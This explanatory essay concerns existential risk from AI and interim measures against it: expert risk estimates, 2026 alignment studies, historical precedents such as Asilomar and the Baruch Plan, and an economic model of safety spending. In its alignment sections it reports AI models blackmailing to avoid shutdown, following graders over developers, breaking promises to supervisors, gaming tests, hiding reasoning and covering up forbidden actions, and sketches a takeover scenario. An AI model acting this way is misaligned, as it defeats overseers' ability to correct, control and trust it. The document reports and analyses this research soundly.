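# Acting on existential risk from AI before there is a tested solution

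## The question: what to do about a risk before there is a solution

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. The concern centres on superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Whether such a system would be safe depends largely on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when it could get away with doing otherwise. AI companies have alignment methods that work tolerably well on the models they sell now, but nobody has a tested solution for superintelligence, meaning a way to build it safely that has been shown to work before anyone depends on it.

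People who agree on all of this still disagree about what to do. An engineer who rejects a bridge design can usually offer a safer one, but no one yet has a safe design for superintelligence. The choice is therefore among interim measures, which lower the risk or gain time without solving alignment. They range from inexpensive steps to restructuring a large industry. Which measures make sense depends on whether people could recover from a failure, how likely a failure is, how far alignment research has progressed, and what researchers could do with more time.

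### Why a mistake could be hard to undo

Developers of ordinary software release it with faults and fix them after they cause failures. People who fear superintelligence expect this approach to stop working, partly because of how developers build AI models.

Developers shape a model's goals through training rather than writing them out line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader (often automated) scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. The score reflects only behaviour, and quite different inner tendencies can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned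 to run to the right, which looked correct as long as the coin stayed there.

A capable model may notice when it is being tested, so testing may not expose faults of this kind. Paul Christiano, who heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026). A misaligned system that can do this could pass its tests and show the fault later, when it has more access and less supervision.

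By that time the system may be able to resist correction. Christiano, quoted in Wells's *Driverless* (2026), defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and a person who tried to stop them would fare no better than one person against the US military. Such a system could resist without robots. In Christiano's account, which Gibbs relays, it could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against each other, and leave the public unsure whether the trouble came from the AI or from a government or company abusing it.

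Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the same, would leave less time to notice any of this. AI might then go from models that people can supervise to models that they cannot in a matter of months.

Each step in this argument can be disputed. Training may instil tendencies that are good enough, evaluators may keep ahead of the models they test, and shortages of data or energy may slow progress. But the conclusion requires only a system that is both misaligned and strong enough to prevent its own repair. The system need not be malicious, and its arrival need not be certain. If such a system arises even once, people will not be able to learn from the failure by fixing it and trying again, as they usually do.

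### How likely informed people think it is

AI has never taken over before, so there is no frequency to calculate and all published probabilities are personal judgements. One of the bleakest comes from Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In a TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and expected human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. He said the figure was not precise. It reflects his view that several of the most basic disputes about AI are unresolved and will stay so until it is too late to change course.

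Christiano opened his Toronto lectures by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" and that it was reasonably likely many people would die. On the second night he declined to give a number, but he gave one soon afterwards on the Dwarkesh Podcast, speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within the year unless the industry slows. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply about a 30% chance of takeover given that superintelligence arrives that soon. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his three-year estimate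 as near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps.

Irving and Christiano have spent years working on AI safety, and people who choose that work are likely to be more worried than other AI researchers. A survey of the wider field partly corrects for this. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) describes the largest so far, carried out in 2023 among 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics have argued that the framing led people to give more alarming answers. The survey also predates three years of rapid progress, which could have moved opinion either way.

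These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Irving's concerns everyone's death, Christiano's concerns a loss of control that some people might survive, and the survey question covered outcomes comparable to extinction. Hinton sounded more hopeful when he introduced Christiano's second lecture, saying there was still "a good chance of managing the risks". The estimates do show that a sizeable share of the people who build and test these systems consider catastrophe a real possibility. Christiano based his argument on that weaker claim, telling his audience that the danger is plausible enough to prepare for, whether the true figure is 5%, 50% or 90%.

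### The state of alignment at the end of 2026

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Research from 2026 gives some idea of why these two opinions are compatible.

Anthropic had already found that models from several companies would sometimes take drastic action in invented scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would remove this behaviour from Anthropic's model, Claude. They measured it with "honeypots", fictional situations that tempt a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 directly on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining a very similar temptation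 only reduced misbehaviour from 22% of cases to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

A quite different set of examples worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. In these examples, a user described their own ethical dilemma, and the assistant, which faced no temptation, gave careful advice. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. In a separate experiment, the team trained models on stories of AIs behaving admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of the character and principles it intends Claude to have. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of the constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

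Alignment training can carry over to situations unlike the ones in the training data, which is an advance. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the honeypots, reached a blackmail rate near zero and still misbehaved far more often than its successors in unfamiliar situations. Its test score had improved much more than its conduct. Kutasov and colleagues lack systematic evidence on how their methods will perform as models grow more capable, and their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. They call the alignment of superintelligent models "still an unsolved problem". They also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat for a higher score if its training rewards cheating.

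That last gap was the subject of a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. Suppose a model behaves well because it has learned what graders reward. As long as the graders reward good behaviour, nobody can distinguish it by its actions from a model that does what its developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model takes to be true about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a collection of invented articles and papers. In one collection the grader rewarded some behaviour that OpenAI's leadership opposed, and in the other the two preferences were reversed. They used training because a capable model might see a preference stated in its instructions as a test. The measure is a simple difference:

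grader gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it and the developer opposes it) − (rate when the grader opposes it and the developer favours it)

The gap is large and positive for a model that follows its grader, negative for one that follows its developer, and near zero for one that is indifferent to both.

The team applied this to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the invented documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. Tests of coding style, such as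 which kind of loop the model writes, showed the same upward trend on average, though its strength varied by test. When the documents set two authorities other than a grader against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. As a check, the team also measured a model trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

These snapshots were not the o3 that OpenAI's customers used, and safety training might have changed the result. Even so, the finding makes high scores on alignment tests less reassuring, because a reward-seeking model may score highly on them because they are tests. Højmark and colleagues point out that further training against bad behaviour may only teach such a model more exactly what graders reward. They expect reward-seeking to grow as companies scale up reinforcement learning.

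One response is interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside a model instead of how it behaves. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team explained why it is needed. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had reached a more optimistic conclusion at the same company seven months earlier. Lindsey also described a loss of visibility. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Misbehaviour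 is also no longer limited to invented scenarios. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Interpretability may not be enough by itself to make up for the lost visibility. Neel Nanda, who works on it at Google DeepMind, thinks it is useful for demonstrating misalignment, but in a passage that Henry quotes he warns that failing to find any "tells us little".

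The most encouraging recent result concerns faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten such faults, including deception and flattery, and measured success with a public benchmark. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten, held up on models more than four times larger, and beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. The experiment left out problems whose answers people cannot reliably judge, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than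 even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of this problem with any fast-moving technology. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, describes it as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend a particular policy.

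Mathematics is one example of this speed. That edition listed gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, among its notable developments. Nine months later, according to Constantin, Christiano could point to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Tests of these systems are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Existential risk is even harder to test for, because only an actual takeover would fully prove that a superintelligence will take over.

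The lack of a tested solution is a reason to wait before building superintelligence, because a failure might be permanent and nobody can yet say how to avoid it. But it is also a reason to doubt that waiting will help. Extra time helps only if people can use it, and researchers who do not know what a solution looks like cannot promise to find one in five years, or even fifty. Waiting also delays the benefits of advanced AI and may let less careful developers catch up.

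Alignment researchers also learn from new models. If dangerous tendencies appear only in stronger systems, a stop at today's level would keep researchers from seeing what they most need to study. The o3 study supports this worry, since the early snapshot alone, with its gap of 16 points, would have given little warning of the 78 that followed. But researchers plainly have work left to do on existing systems. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their experiments on models that Anthropic had already superseded, and were still discovering basic facts about how to train them. The disagreement is about how well lessons from weaker models transfer to stronger ones. If they transfer well, researchers can use a delay to solve the problem at one level and then apply the solution to stronger models; otherwise, developers may end the delay about as ignorant as they began it.

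Extra time can be useful even if it does not produce an alignment method. Christiano argues that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take at least several months and possibly six to twelve. He reasons that a company gains nothing by later slowing down for safety if a rival can steal its methods and keep racing. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he conceded that few people share his view. Better security would not solve alignment, but it would keep open the option of slowing down, and this benefit does not depend on a breakthrough.

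The probability of catastrophe matters more for choosing some measures than others. Henry argues that it should determine how much to spend on research into how AI models work, but not the direction to take, because understanding the technology is useful whether the odds are high or low. This is persuasive for research, but it does not extend to measures that have serious downsides if the danger proves small. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can reasonably fund interpretability and oppose a worldwide stop, while someone who shares Irving's estimate can reasonably demand both interpretability research and a stop.

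### The kinds of interim measure

The proposals differ mainly in how much they constrain the development of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

- Spending on research means more money, staff and compute (the processing power used to train or run AI) for alignment, interpretability and testing. It leaves AI development free to continue, so it helps only if the research arrives in time.
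- Conditional promises, or if-then commitments, oblige a developer to put a given safeguard in place, or to stop, once it observes a given capability. They are a direct answer to the evidence dilemma, because most of the cost falls due only if the danger appears. They also depend on tests that can detect the capability, at a time when such tests are becoming less reliable. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and most efforts to manage these risks remain voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues.
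- Pacing means continuing to develop AI at a deliberately limited speed so that safety work can keep up. Researchers go on seeing new models, but somebody has to decide what speed is slow enough.
- A pause is a stop of limited length, or one that ends when a stated condition is met. Christiano's proposal is a pause on one kind of work, with adequate security as the condition for ending it. Irving calls for a pause in AI development now.
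- A halt is a stop to all work towards more capable AI, with no fixed end date. It suits those who think that no one can yet specify a condition under which it would be safe to resume.

A government or charity can fund research regardless of what others do. But a developer that slows or stops alone may lose its place to one that continues, and a country may fear losing its place to rivals in the same way. Proposals to pace, pause or halt AI development therefore tend to rely on agreements with verification, so that each party can check that the others are complying.

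## Two earlier attempts to hold back a technology: atomic energy in 1946 and recombinant DNA in 1974

Slowing AI would mean holding back before people know how large the danger is or how to control it. Scientists and governments have tried this before. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. In 1974 biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and they kept to the pause. A third attempt began in December 2024 and concerns bacteria that nobody has made yet.

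### The pause on recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA and join pieces from different species. They usually copied the result by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had built a molecule containing DNA from SV40, a virus with tumour genes. A colleague worried that such molecules might get into *E. coli* and endanger laboratory workers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg put off further work because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. In 1973, after other researchers gave *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance, scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the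 risks, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

Berg and ten colleagues answered in July 1974 with an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already carry, and joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for careful thought before other animal DNA was joined in this way. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and draft guidelines. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

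The pause would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading, so nobody had to prove the molecules harmless before work could resume. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end the pause. They had few data. Over the objections of some prominent participants, they concluded that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the principle that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They described four levels:

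| Level | Estimated hazard | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect it to be minimal | Laboratory coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking |
| Low | A new organism, but probably no more harmful or harder to treat than the original | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | The organism might cause significant disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, bacteria with a weakened ability to multiply elsewhere |
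| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

Berg and colleagues relied most on biological barriers: bacteria that could not survive in nature and DNA carriers that could not move to other hosts. They expected these to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". They judged a few experiments too dangerous for any containment then available and asked scientists to keep deferring them. These included cloning toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The participants expected to revise their classifications of experiments up or down with experience.

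NIH turned these proposals into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use *E. coli* altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, animal feeding tests also had to confirm that the bacteria were safe. The rules bound only scientists with NIH money, but other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily.

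The restrictions then loosened quickly, as Johnson (1982) describes in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for the US Congress. By 1978 the original rules looked unnecessarily strict, and a new version allowed changes after public notice, an open committee meeting, and a decision by the NIH director. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical requirements for some experiments with K-12, the *E. coli* strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research from the guidelines. Two committee members had proposed making the guidelines entirely voluntary, but the committee kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The guidelines still exist in revised form, although NIH (2026) has proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards.

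The fears about recombinant DNA turned out to be unfounded. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, wrote that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health.

### Why the pause held

Few people had to cooperate. In 1974 only "several groups" were planning the experiments that worried Berg and the other signatories. NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so once it issued guidelines it could enforce them by withholding money.

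Complying also demanded little of researchers. The Asilomar meeting came seven months after the letter, and most researchers could then continue if they took precautions that microbiologists already knew. They had reason to expect looser rules if the danger proved small. The technique had no practical applications yet, so no company stood to lose an existing product.

Scientists also had a self-interested reason to accept restraint. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977, including one that would have stopped all the research until the risks had been assessed, but none became law. Berg argued that scientists accepted inconvenient rules because they wanted the research to continue and did not want others to write the rules for them. He also thought the public trusted scientists because the warning had come from the people with most to gain from continuing the research.

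Because the hazard was so small, the episode did not test whether the safeguards would have contained a dangerous organism. It is good evidence that researchers can agree on a pause while the danger is still hypothetical, and that a false alarm need not do much harm. The second point depends on the provision for revising the rules, without which a strict rule from 1976 might have stayed in force long after the reasons for it had gone.

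### The Baruch Plan

Time's *Doomsday* compares the biologists' appeal with one from 1939, when a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. By 1946 the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, and governments were making the decisions about atomic energy.

A group of American advisers, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its technical expert, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would hold a worldwide monopoly over most major areas of atomic energy and control the facilities, materials and processes that a country would need to make weapons. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the advisers wanted it to do its own atomic research and development because they thought an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. They left penalties out of the proposal to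 avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, adopted most of this and added penalties. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, he told the United Nations on 14 June 1946 that violators should face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would keep its bombs until adequate international controls were in place.

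Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons, and only then consider how to make sure everyone complied. He also refused to give up the veto, which protected the Soviet Union in a United Nations where most members sided with the United States.

Each proposed order of steps left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to accept outside control of its atomic work while the Americans still had the only bombs. Soviet leaders feared that this would preserve the American monopoly, according to Wikipedia's *Baruch Plan*. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would give up their bombs with no way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Americans were also sending their conventional forces home and saw the Soviet troops in Europe as a threat.

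The Soviet Union might have rejected even a better compromise. The American embassy in Moscow saw no sign that it would abandon its own large atomic project. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without outside control, and the aide concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade it to accept inspection. The Department of Energy's history relies heavily on American records, so its account of Soviet motives may be one-sided, but it also reports that American officials considered no concessions on the overall plan. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on 31 December, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

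Later agreements were narrower. The Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear tests except those underground. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. Both treaties left existing arsenals in place. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, say such agreements have limited the spread of nuclear weapons but not fully prevented it.

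The 1946 attempt to control atomic energy failed even though the danger of atomic bombs was clear. In 1974, biologists agreed to stop some recombinant DNA experiments, though many of them doubted the danger. Proof of harm evidently mattered less than what each party would lose by stopping and whether it could trust the others to stop too.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses one form of each almost exclusively. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail to recognise or control it. It could then spread through people, animals, crops and wild ecosystems. It might not be able to use food with the wrong handedness, but some molecules have no handedness,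 and ordinary *E. coli* can live on a number of them, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

Scientists first warned of the danger of mirror life in 1992, yet the European Union, the United States and China all later funded projects to develop it, some as recently as 2019. The turning point came in December 2024, when 38 prominent scientists published a warning. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass, who work on synthetic cells, wrote that creating mirror bacteria is not worth the risk. Several researchers who once hoped to make them now agree.

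As with superintelligence, nobody has a tested way to control mirror bacteria. Cuéllar and colleagues expect that containment and countermeasures would probably fail, so the main protection is not to make the bacteria. That is easier than it was with atomic weapons, partly because mirror bacteria are probably at least ten years away, although a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that. They also offer little benefit, since chemists can already make useful mirror molecules without them.

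The warning has gained support faster than it has led to binding rules. In 2025 a German government advisory committee on biological safety endorsed its main findings, and a new conference at Asilomar said that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research open to misuse, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports.

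The United States has gone further. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) announced a ban on federal funding for the life-science research it considers most dangerous. The ban covers mirror life, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and scientists who break the rules can lose their federal grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The ban was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Like NIH's controls in 1976, it works through federal funding and does not cover privately funded research; controlling that research would need a new law. As of September 2026 no government had passed a law against mirror-life research.

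Scientists also disagree about where to draw the line. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble a mirror cell's proteins, could help manufacturers make useful molecules but would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that regulators should not put the line "just before the final bad outcome", because a slight breach would then put the world at risk. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, would prefer that nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them provided nobody ever puts one into an organism or a synthetic cell.

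A few scientists doubt the danger. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune reactions in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness. He considers drug-resistant natural germs a greater threat. Researchers can test much of this without making a mirror bacterium, by studying how immune systems and antibiotics act on mirror molecules. Ruslan Medzhitov, a co-author of the warning, told AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, that everyone needs to agree on how to proceed because an accidental escape could devastate the world.

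### How far the comparison with AI goes

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats the first atomic test as a precedent for AI. Before the test in July 1945, physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but they wrote in their report that further work on the problem was "highly desirable". Häggström sees the same pattern in OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023. The company judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources, said that more research was needed, and released it.

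The AI case is worse in at least two respects. The physicists could use known laws to calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but Häggström finds no reliable way to estimate the risk from a new AI model. The first explosion also settled the physicists' question, whereas the risk from AI must be assessed again for each more capable model. Häggström warns that a risk that looks tolerable for one release accumulates over many. If every release independently carried a 2% chance of extinction, the chance after 35 releases would be 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%.

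Writing in 2004 about stem cells and genetically modified crops, Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for later controversies, because economic self-interest and conflicts over values had become so strong. Economic self-interest is an even greater obstacle with AI companies, which compete for customers and investors with the systems they would have to hold back. AI does share one of the advantages Berg described, since some of the most serious warnings come from people who build or test the technology. But it has no common funder that could cut off most of the work.

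AI is also harder to contain than recombinant DNA, because a capable AI system may detect that it is being tested and try to escape, which a weakened strain of *E. coli* cannot do. Biologists could therefore gather evidence about the real hazard inside a laboratory and relax the rules step by step. AI developers can do the same only to the extent that what they learn from today's models also applies to stronger ones.

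Nobody has built superintelligence or mirror bacteria, so people can still act before either exists. Oehm finds the mirror-life debate comparatively easy because mirror molecules are useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria are dangerous and of little use. Useful and dangerous AI can't be separated as cleanly, because the abilities that make a model valuable to a scientist or a programmer may also make it harder to control.

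In that respect AI is closer to atomic energy, where the dangerous technology also gave its owner an advantage. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. The 1946 dispute over which step should come first could easily return. Plan A, a proposed slowdown by the United States and China, and the draft treaty to halt AI both need rivals to accept limits and inspection. Whichever country is ahead will want the inspection to work before it gives up its lead.

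## Charles Jones's calculation of how much to spend now

Spending on safety work is the easiest interim measure to start because it needs no agreement with rivals. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford's business school, asks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) how much income people should give up to make advanced AI less likely to kill them. He assumes that companies will build it, and his main results count only people alive now.

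### The value of a statistical life

US agencies put a dollar value on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This "value of a statistical life" reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, roughly the figure the agencies use, to prevent one expected death.

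If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual US output per head of about $85,000. The sum can exceed a year's output because it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, and people could pay it gradually. If the danger falls sometime in the next two decades, the sum comes to around 5% of GDP (national output) a year.

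Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. The disease killed about 0.3% of those at risk, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Most of that cost was lost economic activity, so "spending" in his sense could include income that people forgo because AI develops more slowly, as well as research grants. Jones lists slowing down among the possible measures in slides from August 2025.

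Leaving out future generations makes the argument easier for governments to use. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They object that arguments based on the far future would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not adopt as policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending.

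### The full model

The simple sum leaves out how much safety the money would buy. It also stretches a value derived from small risks to a large one, although people find each further cut in their income harder to bear. Jones's model allows for both. A typical person chooses how much to consume and how much to spend on safety during a dangerous period, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or does not. The person maximises

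u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c now, x is the spending on safety, δ(x) is the risk that remains, V is the value of the life that follows, and β reduces that value because it comes later. Setting the population at one for simplicity, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

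In the baseline, the risk is 1%, the dangerous period lasts ten years, and unlimited money could remove half the risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That is a poor return by most standards, but the best course in the model is still to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
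|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
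| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Better safety methods can reduce the amount worth spending, since people need to buy less of them. The amount also falls if the methods work very poorly, because the money is better spent on other things.

Nobody knows the true inputs, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the best level was zero in only about 13% of the runs.

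### When nobody knows what to buy

The runs that end in zero combine a small risk with spending that achieves little. The second condition is what one might expect of a problem with no known solution. Jones gives a rule of thumb for when to spend nothing:

(share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove) × (years available) × (value of removing the removable risk, in years of GDP) < 1

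In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is well worth it. If the money were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero. The best amount would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

The rule also implies how effective a person must expect research to be before spending on it is worthwhile. If the risk is 1% over ten years, a full year's GDP would have to remove at least about 8% of the danger. If the risk is 10%, the threshold is about 0.8%. So people who are very worried about AI can justify spending on research they expect to fail, while those who think the risk is tiny need to be much more confident that it will work.

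A government also has to choose one budget without knowing which of the 10 million runs resembles reality. The average of the best budgets for each run, 8.1%, is not necessarily the best single budget. But spending something is still justified, because by the same rule of thumb the first dollar returns about three times its cost on average, even counting the runs in which it does no good.

A harder objection is that Jones assumes the first dollar helps most, whereas alignment might need a breakthrough that small efforts never reach. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to expect diminishing returns anyway. If nobody can tell whether a problem needs ten years of one person's work or ten thousand, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Returns diminish because each doubling takes more work than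 the last. This argument holds only if the extra money pays for relevant work and the problem can be solved.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that society should pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even at the very low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Their calculation compares a risky future with one in which payment guarantees a good outcome, so it is less useful than Jones's model for deciding whether to fund research that might not work.

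### What funders spend today

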